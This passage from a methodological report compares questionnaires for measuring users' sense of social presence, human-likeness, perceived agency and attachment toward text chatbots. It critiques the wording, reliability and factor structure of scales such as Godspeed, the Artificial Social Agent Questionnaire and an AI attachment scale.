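When someone rates "My partner noticed me" after talking to a person, they are describing how the partner behaved, because nobody doubts that people can notice things. When the partner is a chatbot, the rating also depends partly on what the user believes about chatbots. A user who felt noticed might give a high rating for that reason, or a low one because they believe software can't notice anything. From the number alone, a researcher can't distinguish that low rating from one given by a user who felt ignored.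 "I could tell how the chatbot felt" has the same problem, since a user might disagree because the chatbot's mood was hard to read or because they think it has no moods.

Adding "it felt as if" lets Ruth report the experience without endorsing the belief. *Towards a multiscale QoE assessment of mediated social communication* (Toet, Mioch and colleagues, 2022), a paper on measuring the quality of experience in conversations through technology, includes a similarly hedged item in its draft questionnaire, that the other person "appeared to feel my presence". The item was written for human partners, but the phrasing suits chatbots even better. A researcher who wants to measure the belief itself could keep the blunter version, as long as its score stays out of the presence total.

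The item on distraction fails for a different reason. A human partner may glance at a phone, but a chatbot user sees nothing that could compete for the chatbot's attention. The closest equivalent is the chatbot forgetting or misreading what the user wrote, and an item about that would rate how well the software works. The item on understanding needs no rewording, but it has the weakness already described.

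So only one of the four still measures the feeling of company after the change. Most of the items that fail come from outside the co-presence subscale, but parts of that subscale need work too. "The chatbot caught my attention" is true of any new app. Toet and colleagues complain that the co-presence items have nothing to do with physical closeness, but this is an advantage for a text chatbot, which shares no room with its user. A reworded set is a new scale, though, so the 2004 alphas don't carry over to it.

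Rewording also affects the paired items, which ask about the respondent and the partner separately. When two people talk, it is informative if one reports being distracted but says the other was not. A user may be half watching television while the chatbot answers every message promptly. An average of the user's own attention and the attention they credit to the chatbot would then describe neither. The robot study scored the self and the robot separately, and chatbot studies would benefit from doing the same.

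### The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire

Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025) designed *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* for machines from the start, rather than rewording a scale written for people. They use "artificial social agent" to mean anything from a chatbot to a robot that interacts with people in line with human social rules. They wanted to stop researchers from inventing a new questionnaire for each study. In six years of papers from one leading conference, they found 81 studies that used 89 questionnaires, 76 percent of which appeared in only one paper.

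More than 120 people from the field took part in the work. They grouped the 189 qualities that those studies had measured into 19 constructs, such as usability, trust, attentiveness, intentionality and social presence. Eight of the participants proposed 431 items, and the team reduced these to 90 by asking experts which items fitted which construct and analysing survey answers. A short form has 24 items, one for each construct or part of a construct. Respondents rate each item from −3 (disagree) to 3 (agree).

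The questionnaire defines social presence as the degree to which the user perceives a social entity in the interaction. It has three items on it:

- The agent has a social presence.
- The agent is a social entity.
- I have the same social presence as the agent.

The researcher puts the agent's name in place of "the agent". The short form keeps only the item about being a social entity.

These three items are among the weaker parts of the questionnaire. Their alpha was 0.67 across 1,066 people, against an average of 0.72 for all constructs, and it fell from 0.71 in the 2021 sample to 0.62 in the 2022 one. Much of the gap between this and the alphas of Networked Minds comes from having three items instead of six, so a longer set might do better. The wording is harder to fix. Few people outside research use the phrase "social presence", and some may take it to mean being active on social media.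 It is unclear what Ruth would mean if she agreed that she had the *same* social presence as a chatbot. "Is a social entity" is clearer, but agreeing with it means judging what kind of thing the chatbot is, and Ruth could reject that label and still feel that she had company.

Experts also had trouble with these items. In one study, each expert saw the definition of a construct with four items, two written for it and two for another construct, and had to pick the two that belonged. When the items that didn't belong were about social presence, experts wrongly accepted them a quarter of the time. No other construct had a higher rate, though this was still under the study's cut-off of 30 percent. The next highest rates were for natural behaviour, human-like behaviour and attentiveness, which are all close in meaning to social presence. The mistakes may therefore be due as much to overlap between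 the concepts as to poorly written items.

Networked Minds covers a broader range of experiences under social presence than Fitrianie and colleagues' scale does. Harms and Biocca count "My partner remained focused on me throughout our interaction" as social presence, while Fitrianie and colleagues use almost the same sentence to measure attentiveness. They also put the item about being influenced by a partner's moods under the user's emotions, and "Reciprocated my actions" under user-agent interplay. Someone who felt listened to but did not regard the chatbot as a social entity could therefore score high on Networked Minds and low on Fitrianie and colleagues' social presence scale. Neither score would be a mistake, since the two teams define the term differently. On the narrow definition adopted here, attention and mutual influence probably accompany or cause the feeling of company rather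 than form part of it. This favours Fitrianie and colleagues' division, although their three social presence items still don't capture the feeling very well.

To test the structure, the team had 532 people in 2021 and 534 in 2022 each watch a 30-second video of somebody else with an agent and answer on that person's behalf. The 29 agents included Siri, Alexa, a robot dog, the chess computer Deep Blue and several film robots, as well as a real dog, a fish and a zombie. None was a text-only chatbot. The authors acknowledge that watching may not produce the same scores as taking part, and say they are collecting ratings from people who have interacted with agents themselves. They don't expect the difference to affect their conclusions about reliability and validity, which rest mainly on correlations. That is reasonable for an item like "is easy to use", which an onlooker can judge, but less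 so for presence, which the person in the conversation feels and an onlooker can only infer, probably from how friendly the agent looks. The items may correlate differently with each other once people answer for themselves.

The team could not get a single factor model of all the constructs to run properly, so they tested smaller groups of the constructs that correlated most. These smaller models fitted well, including on a separate 2022 sample with 15 new agents.

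The best evidence for the presence items is how well viewers' ratings matched predictions three experts had made of how high each agent would score on each construct. For social presence, the predictions and ratings correlated at 0.71, compared with a median of 0.50 across the constructs. On a scale from −3 to 3, viewers gave the robot dog 0.03, Alexa −0.77 and Deep Blue −1.21, roughly the order most people would expect. But separating last month's chatbot from this month's takes more precision than separating a robot dog from a chess computer.

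Fitrianie and colleagues did not evaluate responsiveness, a scale's ability to detect change in the same person. They thought it matters in health care, where patients get better or worse, but matters less when someone is rating an interaction. That makes sense for one-off comparisons of agents, but it means their evidence doesn't show that the scores would follow a change in Ruth's experience over several months.

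### A scale for robots

In *Development and validation of a robot social presence measurement dimension scale*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), working in China, drew largely on Networked Minds and related scales. They collected 105 items from existing scales, cut them to 24 with the help of three experts, and kept 17 in five groups: presence, attention, mutual understanding, emotional interdependence and the perception of interactive behaviour. The alphas ranged from 0.70 to 0.84. Attention, which has only two items, had the lowest.

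The final survey went out to 719 people, and the team used the answers of the 494 who said they had experience with social robots. Respondents didn't interact with a robot during the study. They rated statements about "social robots" in general, so their answers probably reflect an overall opinion formed from past encounters. The survey therefore can't show how well the scale measures presence in a particular conversation. The team also didn't test whether a more sociable robot scores higher than a less sociable one.

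Some items measure usefulness. One of them, "I was able to work with social robots to complete a job", is in the group on interactive behaviour, along with an item about whether the robot helped. If it were adapted for chatbots, an assistant that fixes spreadsheets would score well on it even among users who don't feel that someone is present.

Chen and colleagues also dropped all the items on emotional understanding. The experts and users they consulted said that people seldom pay attention to robots' emotions because current robots have fixed faces and few expressions. Using the scale for chatbots would keep this omission, but the reason for it doesn't apply to them, because they produce fluent sentences about sympathy, worry and delight.

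### Items written for one study

Many researchers use none of these scales. In *How to express social presence*, Sievers and Russwinkel (2026) adapted seven items from earlier studies, although they knew of Chen and colleagues' scale. Their 32 participants had short conversations with two human-shaped Pepper robots that answered using a large language model. In a second round, one robot could also see the participant and comment on, say, their clothes, while the other could remember the previous conversation. After each conversation, participants used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate statements such as "I felt like I was talking to a real person" and "I felt like someone was really listening to me."

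The items are easy to understand, and most concern a feeling, though not always the same one. "I found the conversation captivating" is about interest, and "I felt that there was a certain personal connection" comes close to attachment. The seven ratings also changed by different amounts when the robot could see. The rating for paying attention rose from 3.13 to 3.84, the only statistically significant change after correction for multiple tests. The rating for someone really listening barely changed, from 3.06 to 3.09, although the two statements seem to mean nearly the same thing. The study had too few participants for this to be strong evidence, but it fits the idea that people can find a machine attentive without feeling that anyone is there. The difference between the two items is lost in the average of all seven, which rose from 2.73 to 3.0.

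*The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, shows two further risks. Its social presence items, adapted from Biocca's work, include the statement that the chatbot's "avatar or appearance helped create a sense of presence". This item asks people to explain their feeling instead of reporting it, and it makes no sense for a chatbot without an avatar. The questionnaire also measures anthropomorphism with the statement "Interacting with the chatbot felt like interacting with another social being", which is very nearly the definition of social presence. Any correlation between presence and anthropomorphism in such a study would partly come from measuring the same thing under two names.

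### What speaks for each

Networked Minds is the strongest candidate for measuring how a conversation felt. Sterna and Zibrek recommend it because its items refer to no particular task, and its six subscales let a researcher see whether a change to the chatbot affected users' sense of company or only clarity. It is also the only one of the three published scales whose developers compared text with other media, though the result was awkward. The full 36 items are too many to ask after every conversation, and too many of them measure something other than co-presence. For a text chatbot, the co-presence subscale is the best starting point, with "as if" wording and separate scores for the user and the chatbot.

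The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire is better for comparing a chatbot with other machines, because scores are available for the 29 agents. It has validated Dutch, German and Chinese versions and a table of sample sizes for comparing two agents. Its authors recommend using the short form for all constructs and the long form for those a study focuses on. This suits a developer who wants to know whether a new version seems more attentive or intentional as well as more present. Only 6 percent of respondents gave the lowest or highest possible score on the three presence items, which leaves room at both ends of the scale. But one item calling the agent a "social entity" is too little to support a conclusion about presence, so a study mainly about presence should add items on the feeling itself.

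Chen and colleagues' scale is a reasonable choice for surveying people about robots they have experience with, particularly in Chinese. For text chatbots, there is no reason to prefer it to the scales it draws on.

Home-made items have the advantage of plain language. "I felt like someone was really listening to me" is closer to what Ruth would say about her evenings than anything in the validated scales, and a developer can easily add a sentence like that to a reworded co-presence subscale. The combined set would need its own test with people who have just finished talking to a chatbot, including some who use it only for spreadsheets.

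## Choosing a scale of human-likeness and perceived agency

Feeling accompanied by a chatbot is different from having a view about what it is. A user may think its messages read as if a person had written them, believe it has a mind that wants and feels things, or tend to see minds everywhere, even in furniture. A developer can change how the messages read and should worry if they give users false beliefs about a mind, but has no influence over a user's general tendency to see minds in things.

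Researchers often combine human-likeness and perceived agency in one score. Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026), in *Why should I use social chatbots?*, had 180 people read conversations with companion chatbots and rate each chatbot on four pairs of opposites. One pair contrasted "machine-like" with "human-like", and another contrasted having no will of its own with having one. All four went into a single anthropomorphism score. The term "anthropomorphism" encourages this because researchers have defined it in several ways. Damholdt, Quick and colleagues (2023), in *A Scoping Review of HRI Research on 'Anthropomorphism'*, found seven definitions in 57 robot studies. In 26 of those studies, researchers altered an existing questionnaire, and in 17 they wrote their own. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, reviewed 22 studies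 of chatbots built on language models and found that most writers now define anthropomorphism as attributing human qualities to a machine, but still measure it in very different ways.

### Godspeed's word pairs

Many robot researchers start with the Godspeed questionnaire. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots*, introduced it for engineers who wanted to evaluate their robots but had no training in experimental psychology. Respondents rate the robot on five-point scales between pairs of words, and the 24 pairs form five indices.

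| Index | Word pairs |
|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | machinelike/humanlike, fake/natural, artificial/lifelike, unconscious/conscious, moving rigidly/moving elegantly |
| Animacy | artificial/lifelike, mechanical/organic, dead/alive, apathetic/responsive, stagnant/lively, inert/interactive |
| Likeability | unfriendly/friendly, awful/nice, dislike/like, unpleasant/pleasant, unkind/kind |
| Perceived intelligence | unintelligent/intelligent, incompetent/competent, foolish/sensible, ignorant/knowledgeable, irresponsible/responsible |
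| Perceived safety | agitated/calm, anxious/relaxed, quiescent/surprised |

For the anthropomorphism index, Bartneck and colleagues converted six rating items by Aaron Powers and Sara Kiesler into pairs of opposites. This assumes that the more humanlike something seems, the less machinelike it seems. In support, they cited Powers and Kiesler's finding that ratings of human-likeness and machine-likeness correlated at −0.23. But true opposites should have a much stronger negative correlation, which suggests that the two can vary fairly independently. A chatbot that sends warm, fluent replies within a second at any hour could easily seem both humanlike and machinelike.

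The converted index was internally consistent, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.93. Bartneck and colleagues acknowledged that they had few validated questionnaires to compare theirs with, and they based their case for validity on the expertise of the people who wrote the original items. They also acknowledged having no study large enough for a test-retest analysis, which they described as splitting the participants into two groups. Even with a large sample, that method would not show whether one person's score stays stable, since nobody would answer twice.

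In the HRI Scale Database entry *Godspeed scale*, reviewers compared the questionnaire with a 13-point checklist for scales in human-robot interaction. They credited Bartneck and colleagues with defining the constructs, choosing items that fit the definitions, listing the items and reporting reliability. They found too few respondents per item, no factor analysis, no test of validity and no record of which items the team had dropped or why. The entry gives a rating of 23 percent, although the four credited points out of 13 would be 31 percent. The reviewers also marked Godspeed down for not discussing how the items came about, which seems harsh, because Bartneck and colleagues' paper traces its anthropomorphism and animacy items to earlier studies. The missing factor analysis is the most serious gap, because Bartneck and colleagues could not know without one whether people's answers fall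 into the questionnaire's five groups.

### Scores that rise together

*Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect* (Ho and MacDorman, 2017) reports correlations between 0.67 and 0.89 among the indices for anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability. The anthropomorphism and animacy indices share the artificial/lifelike pair, which guarantees some overlap between them but can't explain their overlap with likeability. Because every score contains some random error, 0.89 is about as high a correlation as two measures of the same thing usually reach. People may like humanlike robots better, in which case the constructs are distinct but correlated. Even then, a researcher couldn't tell from these scores whether a change made a chatbot seem more human or just nicer.

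Ho and MacDorman had already written indices of humanness, attractiveness and eeriness to study the "uncanny valley", the idea that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, until a near-perfect likeness becomes disturbing. Ratings on these indices formed two clusters, one of robots and one of computer-animated people, with little variation within each. They attributed this to word pairs in which one word fits one category and its opposite fits the other. To find such pairs, they asked 30 people to sort 12 characters (five robots, five animations and two humans) into categories of their own and to say which words mattered for each category.

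Ho and MacDorman then asked a random sample of 1,311 students to rate the 12 characters while a short clip of each played in a loop. The revised eeriness index was almost unrelated to humanness (a correlation of 0.04), so scales can separate how human something seems from how people feel about it. The humanness index ended up with five pairs and an alpha of 0.84: synthetic/real, inanimate/living, human-made/human-like, mechanical movement/biological movement, and without definite lifespan/mortal. Four of the five had been lopsided for at least one category in the sorting task, but Ho and MacDorman kept them because they performed well in the survey.

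The bunching can hide differences between chatbots. Ruth knows that this month's version and last month's are both software. If she decides which category each belongs to before choosing a word, she will rate both near "synthetic", even if the new one writes much better.

Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng, in *Perception and evaluation in human-robot interaction* (2021), had further complaints about Godspeed. Some pairs, such as awful/nice, aren't simple opposites. Many have a pleasant word at the high end, so respondents who like the robot can choose that end every time. For their own Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale, they replaced the pairs with single words that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("totally"). They collected 44 words from Godspeed and other sources and merged the synonyms, which left 37. Then 360 people each rated a picture of one of 20 robots. The factor analysis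 left 16 words in four groups:

- sociability (warm, likeable, trustworthy, friendly)
- animacy (alive, natural, real, human-like)
- agency (self-reliant, rational, intentional, intelligent)
- disturbance (creepy, scary, uncanny, weird)

"Human-like" and "intentional" are in different groups, which is better than a single score. The agency group, however, measures perceived agency less well than its name suggests. A factor loading shows how closely an item follows its group, with 1 as the usual maximum. "Rational" had a loading of 0.90 on the agency group and "intentional" only 0.61, the lowest of the four items, so the group mostly measures reasoning ability. The paper's tables for the three later studies, which tested the structure on new data, list "conscious" in place of the final scale's "self-reliant". If those tables are right, Spatola and colleagues never confirmed the agency group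 in the form they published.

Reviewers gave the scale 92 percent in the HRI Scale Database's *Human Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES)* (2025) entry. It lost a point for having fewer than ten respondents per item, though 360 people for 37 words is only just short of that. The checklist shows which steps a research team took, but a high rating doesn't mean the words fit the construct someone else wants to measure.

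### Agency and experience

Psychologists who study *mind perception* ask which mental abilities people credit to other people, animals and machines. In the best-known study, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) had more than 2,000 people compare pairs of characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot and God, on 18 mental capacities. The answers formed two dimensions. *Experience* covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. *Agency* covers self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication, thought and recognising emotions. Respondents credited God with a lot of agency but little experience, and the robot with some agency and almost no experience.

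The two dimensions help separate beliefs that the phrase "having a mind" combines. Ruth's belief that her chatbot wants to help is about agency. The man who stopped telling Day absurd things because it felt mean was reacting as if Day could be hurt, which is closer to experience. A company might need to respond differently to each, since someone who thinks a chatbot has its own aims may follow or distrust its advice, while someone who thinks it suffers may feel unable to leave.

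However, Gray, Gray and Wegner use "agency" more broadly than this report uses "perceived agency". Their sense includes memory and communication, and current chatbots plainly have some version of both. A user could rate a chatbot highly on those two capacities while being certain that it wants nothing.

Psychologists also disagree about whether people perceive minds along two dimensions. The HRI Scale Database lists a 40-item study by Kara Weisman and colleagues with three dimensions (heart, body and mind), a 20-item scale by Bertram Malle with five, and a 2022 paper arguing for only one. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the different lists of items, since respondents can't distinguish capacities they aren't asked about. Chatbot researchers mainly need to know whether users' beliefs about intention are separate from their beliefs about skill, and testing this requires enough items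 about each.

### Intention, competence and feeling

Greg Trafton and colleagues published the Perception of Agency Scale in 2024 to measure agency alone. According to the HRI Scale Database's entry *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024), they hold that people perceive agency in something when they think its actions come mainly from its own thoughts and feelings rather than its surroundings. This definition is close to perceived agency and more demanding than Gray, Gray and Wegner's, but the scale's items are less strict than the definition.

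| Scale | Intention | Competence | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godspeed | none | competent, knowledgeable, intelligent, sensible | conscious |
| Robotic Social Attributes Scale | none | capable, reliable, competent, knowledgeable | happy, feeling, compassionate, emotional |
| Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale, agency group | intentional, perhaps self-reliant | rational, intelligent | none |
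| Gray, Gray and Wegner's capacities | planning, self-control | memory, thought, communication | pain, fear, pleasure, joy |
| Perception of Agency Scale | acts with purpose, has goals, can create new goals, wanted to perform these actions | can adapt, can perform many types of tasks, would do well in other environments | can show emotions |

The sorting is partly a matter of judgement, since planning could count as a skill and consciousness isn't quite a feeling. But only the Perception of Agency Scale has several items directly about intention, four of its 13. (A fourteenth, "has a face", only checks that respondents are paying attention.) Six others concern competence, including communicating, adapting, and how well the system would do as an actor or dinner host. The remaining three ask whether it shows emotions, responds to how people treat it, and treats others as if they had minds.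 Trafton and colleagues treat the scale as measuring one thing, so all 13 answers go into a single score.

For a chatbot, that score has the flaw Slater found in the Army presence questionnaire. If a company releases a version that handles more kinds of task, users will agree more strongly that it "can perform many types of tasks" and "can adapt to different situations", and the agency score will rise even if nobody's view of its intentions has changed. The HRI Scale Database rates the scale at 100 percent. Trafton helped build the database and write its checklist, so the rating isn't independent, but most of the checklist points are facts a reader could verify in the paper.

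The warmth items in the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, which was developed through a factor analysis of Godspeed's words, don't match the definition of warmth. The HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) entry defines warmth as whether something *intends* to help or harm. That definition exactly fits Ruth's belief that the chatbot wants to help, but none of the six warmth items (happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate and emotional) mentions an intention. The instruction also asks how well the words fit "the category robots", so the score describes robots in general.

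Jaime Banks's Perceived Moral Agency Scale (2019) takes a different approach, with one group of items on morality and another on dependency, meaning reliance on programming or human control (HRI Scale Database, *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)*, 2024). Banks counts high dependency as an absence of agency. This is reasonable for people who think a programmed thing can't have aims, but the users who suspected Day of having an agenda knew that it was an AI. One of them could agree both that Day depends entirely on its programming and that it wanted to change the subject.

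The intentionality items of the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire are another option for a developer who already uses that questionnaire.

### Items that need a body

Robot researchers wrote most of these items for something people could look at. "Moving rigidly/moving elegantly" and "mechanical movement/biological movement" don't apply to text. The Perception of Agency Scale includes items on how well the robot would do in a local theatre production or at hosting a dinner party, including the cooking. A chatbot would score low on these because it can't do physical tasks, which has nothing to do with whether it has intentions. The attention check would also cause a problem, because some chatbots have an avatar with a face and others have only a logo. A researcher who treats one answer as correct may exclude people who were paying attention.

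Other items make sense but can't distinguish one chatbot from another. Every working chatbot is "interactive" rather than "inert" and "responsive" rather than "apathetic", at least in the sense that it answers, so most users will give them all the highest rating on these items.

The most troublesome items can be taken literally or as asking for an impression. A chatbot is artificial intelligence, so a literal-minded user will choose "artificial" over "lifelike" whatever the conversation was like, while another user will rate the prose. Software that people built to write as they do is both human-made and human-like, so the two ends of "human-made/human-like" aren't opposites. On "without definite lifespan/mortal", a user who worries that the company will withdraw her chatbot might well choose "mortal".

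Researchers working with language models have started to trim and reword the pairs. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether people would humanise GPT-4 less if they saw ten of its answers to a question instead of one. They kept four of Godspeed's anthropomorphism pairs, dropped the one on movement, and asked 19 participants to rate "the responses" instead of a robot. Ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions, but a sample that small would have revealed only a fairly large effect.

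The interviews are more informative because they show what people were rating. One participant found the answers machine-like because they were too formal, like well-written textbook passages. Others found them vague, unempathetic or too long, and therefore machine-like. A participant who saw ten different answers gave the highest score for lifelike because they varied, the reverse of what the researchers had hoped for. These are all judgements of writing style, and they are a good measure of how human the messages seem. The fourth pair doesn't fit because a response can't be conscious or unconscious, so participants had to decide for themselves whether to answer about the text, the model or the whole idea.

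Rüth and colleagues changed the wording more freely. Along with "machine-like/human-like" and "artificial/lifelike", they asked whether the chatbot communicates naturally, which a reader can judge. This is probably the best single item on human-likeness for a text chatbot in any of these studies. They also added a pair about having a will of its own, which measures perceived agency and belongs in a separate score.

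Researchers could also start from a scale that does not assume the system has a body. The database lists the Partner Modelling Questionnaire (Doyle and colleagues, 2023), which has 18 items on how people see speech interfaces as dialogue partners. The items fall into three groups, covering human-likeness in communication, competence, and flexibility. Because a voice suggests a speaker more strongly than text does, the items would need a trial with text users before anyone relied on them.

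Any of the robot scales needs a trial too. Pithayarungsarit, Saad and Trafton pooled public data from studies that had used two popular robot scales unaltered (*A Systematic Approach for Validating Scales Using Open Data*, 2026 conference talk). They found only moderate support for the developers' proposed groups of items, and limited generalisation from one type of stimulus to another. If a scale's structure is unreliable among robots, there is little reason to expect it to hold for a page of text.

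### People who see minds everywhere

Adam Waytz, John Cacioppo and Nicholas Epley published the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire in 2010 to measure a person's general tendency to humanise things. Its 15 questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10, cover animals, machines and the natural world. They include "To what extent do cows have intentions?", "To what extent does a car have free will?" and "To what extent does the wind have intentions?" Other questions are about emotions, consciousness and having a mind of one's own.

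The questions on animals differ from the rest because someone who says that a cheetah experiences emotions is probably right, whereas someone who says the same of a television set is wrong. According to the database, the scale has two dimensions, animals and non-animals. Researchers interested in chatbots should score the non-animal questions separately.

This questionnaire isn't about any particular chatbot, so a score on it can't show what one does to its users. Swoopes and colleagues gave it to their participants once, before they saw any of GPT-4's answers, which is the right time. If a developer randomly assigns people to two versions of a chatbot and gives them the questionnaire beforehand, the groups' average scores will differ only by chance, even if one version convinces everybody that it is in love with them. Giving it afterwards doesn't solve this. An impressive conversation might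 slightly change people's answers about robots and computers, but it shouldn't change their answers about fish and mountains, and the developer would have spoiled a measure of the person without gaining a good measure of the product.

The questionnaire still has uses in a study of chatbots. Knowing how readily each person humanises things lets a researcher account for some of the differences between people, see the differences between chatbot versions more clearly, and check whether a version affects some people more than others. Swoopes and colleagues' participants, mostly from computer science, scored low, which they noted left little humanising for the ten answers to reduce. The questionnaire as they printed it asks about the consciousness of the average robot twice. The repeat probably replaced a question about intentions, since only two of the 15 questions concern intentions, fewer than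 for any other quality. If participants answered that version, their totals aren't quite comparable with other people's.

The tendency also affects scores that are supposed to describe the machine. In one of the studies by Spatola and colleagues, 1,086 people rated five robots on sliders from 1 to 100. A cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, divided them into two groups. One group gave the robots an average of 23 for agency, 17 for sociability and 15 for animacy, and the other gave the same robots 45, 44 and 32. The analysis was bound to find high and low scorers, but generous use of the slider probably doesn't explain the gap, because the groups gave nearly the same ratings for disturbance (31 and 30). So a good part of a human-likeness or agency score reflects who is answering. If a company compares its own devoted users with a rival's new ones, without random assignment,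 the difference in scores may mostly reflect the people rather than the chatbots.

### Seeming human without seeming to want anything

Human-likeness and perceived agency often rise together, but not always, so a developer can't measure only one. When Spatola and colleagues ranked robots by how human their bodies looked, agency ratings tended to rise with the ranking. In their last study, 81 students met the same metre-high robot, which either stood by and moved or also held a conversation, with a hidden operator choosing its lines. Its movements were identical in both conditions. The students who talked with it rated it higher on animacy and on agency, and the conversation accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in each. Words alone can therefore raise both scores, which is relevant to a chatbot that communicates only in words.

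That is a fairly loose association. "Human-like" had a loading of only 0.15 on the agency group of the same scale. People can also see intentions where there is no human likeness. Viewers of a 1940s film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel describe its plain, moving geometric shapes as having motives. Day is a closer case for text, since some people who suspected it of having an agenda also called it "it".

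A user who believes a chatbot is conscious can get a lower anthropomorphism score than one who is sure it isn't. Take the four pairs that Swoopes and colleagues used, each scored from 1 to 5. One user finds the messages entirely natural, humanlike and lifelike but is sure that nothing is conscious, and answers 5, 5, 5 and 1, for an average of 4. Another finds the writing so-so but believes there is a conscious being behind it, and answers 3, 3, 3 and 5, for an average of 3.5. The same can happen with the scale of Rüth and colleagues, despite its alpha of 0.77. With four items that vary about equally, that alpha implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.46, so many people could find a chatbot human-like and still deny that it has a will.

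*Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* reports an experiment in which people attributed more agency to a robot that obeyed social norms than to one that broke them, although breaking norms might be expected to make a robot seem more independent. People may have taken the rule-breaking for a malfunction, or they may have rated the better-behaved robot higher on everything, as Godspeed's respondents may do with robots they like. If the second explanation is right, a chatbot would get a high agency score simply for being polite.

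A chatbot's perceived intention needs its own items and its own score. The four intention items in the Perception of Agency Scale are the best available starting point, but "has goals" is true of any chatbot whose makers gave it some, as Day's makers did, so even a sceptical engineer could agree with it. Items on intention should leave out the "as if" that helps in a presence item. Two plainer statements might better separate the company's intention from the chatbot's: "The company designed this chatbot to keep me talking" and "The chatbot itself wants to keep me talking." Ruth could agree with either, both or neither, but only agreement with the second would count towards perceived agency. Nobody has tested these statements yet, and some people may mean the second only as a figure of speech, so a researcher should ask a few respondents what they meant.

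## Choosing a scale of attachment or dependence

Ruth could be certain that her chatbot wants nothing and still turn to it after every bad day. Items on human-likeness or intention would miss this reliance because they don't cover what she uses the chatbot for or what she would lose without it. Since 2024, psychologists have published many questionnaires on such bonds, but the words "attachment" and "dependence" in their titles don't reliably indicate what they measure.

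### What an attachment figure does

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory to explain how infants behave towards the adults who care for them, and later researchers applied it to romantic love, grief and pets. A girl in a playground stays where she can see her father, which psychologists call *proximity seeking*. When she falls, she runs to him for comfort, which makes him her *safe haven*. She dares to climb higher because he is there, which makes him her *secure base*. Many psychologists add a fourth sign, *separation distress*, which she shows if he leaves. She doesn't treat the other parents this way, even if she likes them.

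Psychologists use two dimensions to describe how people differ in their bonds. Attachment *anxiety* is the worry that the other person will leave or doesn't care enough, which leads people to demand reassurance. Attachment *avoidance* is discomfort with closeness, which leads people to keep their distance. People who are low on both are secure. Neither dimension measures how strong the bond is. A woman who trusts her husband completely scores low on both, but so would a stranger asked the same questions about him.

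A chatbot is an unusual attachment figure. *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (Yang and Oshio, 2025) points out that it is always available, can't hug anyone and can't choose to leave, and so expects users to have little fear of abandonment. But the company behind a chatbot can change or withdraw it, and users could reasonably worry about that. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved after an update altered their companion's personality.

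### Seven items on affection and distance

Yang and Oshio first tested whether AI serves the attachment functions at all. In April 2024, they gave 56 young Chinese adults a survey that psychologists use to find out whom people turn to. It has two questions for each of three functions. Thirteen participants included AI among those they most like to spend time with, and 25 among those they don't like to be away from. Eleven wanted to be with it when upset, and 42 would count on it for advice. Nine would want to tell it first about an achievement, and 22 felt they could always count on it.

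The widely reported figure that 75 percent of people turn to AI for advice comes from 42 of 56 volunteers recruited from a Chinese social network. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Asking for advice is also weak evidence of a bond, since people take advice from sources they have no attachment to, such as tax offices.

Yang and Oshio credited AI with a function if a participant chose it on either of two questions. By this rule, 77 percent used AI as a safe haven, or 43 people, 42 of whom had chosen it for advice. Only 20 percent chose it on the question about being upset, which is much closer to what Bowlby meant by a safe haven. Their figure of 75 percent for the secure base can't be right, because 9 people chose AI on one of its questions and 22 on the other, which makes at most 31 people, or 55 percent.

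The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale began with 20 candidate items, ten for anxiety and ten for avoidance. Some were adapted from questionnaires about people and pets, and others were based on what users told the researchers. Sixty-three people rated all 20 from 1 to 7. The final scale kept the seven items that had a loading above 0.40 on only one factor.

| What the respondent agrees with | Dimension | Origin | Pilot loading |
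|---|---|---|---|
| Often wishing the AI's feelings were as strong as one's own | Anxiety | Scale about people | 0.91 |
| Needing the AI's affection in order to feel accepted | Anxiety | Scale about pets | 0.87 |
| Often asking it for intimacy and commitment | Anxiety | Scale about pets | 0.77 |
| Often asking it for more feeling | Anxiety | Scale about people | 0.76 |
| Being uncomfortable about opening up to it | Avoidance | Scale about people | 0.96 |
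| Preferring not to get too close to it | Avoidance | Scale about pets | 0.56 |
| Preferring to hide one's deep feelings from it | Avoidance | Scale about people | 0.47 |

One of the discarded items concerned worry about becoming dependent on AI, so a high score doesn't directly measure dependence. The pilot had about three respondents per item, far fewer than the ten that Boateng and colleagues recommend. Yang and Oshio defended the sample size by citing evidence that a small sample is enough when items load strongly, but two of the three avoidance items did not load strongly.

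The main study, in May 2024, had 242 participants with an average age of 24, of whom 169 were women. A confirmatory analysis supported the two groups of items. Alpha for avoidance rose from 0.67 in the pilot to 0.79, but alpha for anxiety fell from 0.90 to 0.69, which means the average correlation among the four anxiety items roughly halved, from about 0.69 to 0.36. Scores were less spread out in the main study, which lowers alpha, but with the same amount of error this would have lowered it only to about 0.85. The pilot figure was probably too high because Yang and Oshio had picked the items that performed best in that small group. A month later, 108 participants answered again, and their scores on each dimension correlated at 0.69 with their earlier ones.

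The correlations with other measures were mostly weak. People higher in anxiety towards AI had lower self-esteem (−0.24) and were slightly more anxious in human relationships (0.17). People higher in avoidance had a less favourable attitude to AI (−0.19) and used it less often (−0.18). Avoidance of AI was unrelated to avoidance of people (0.00).

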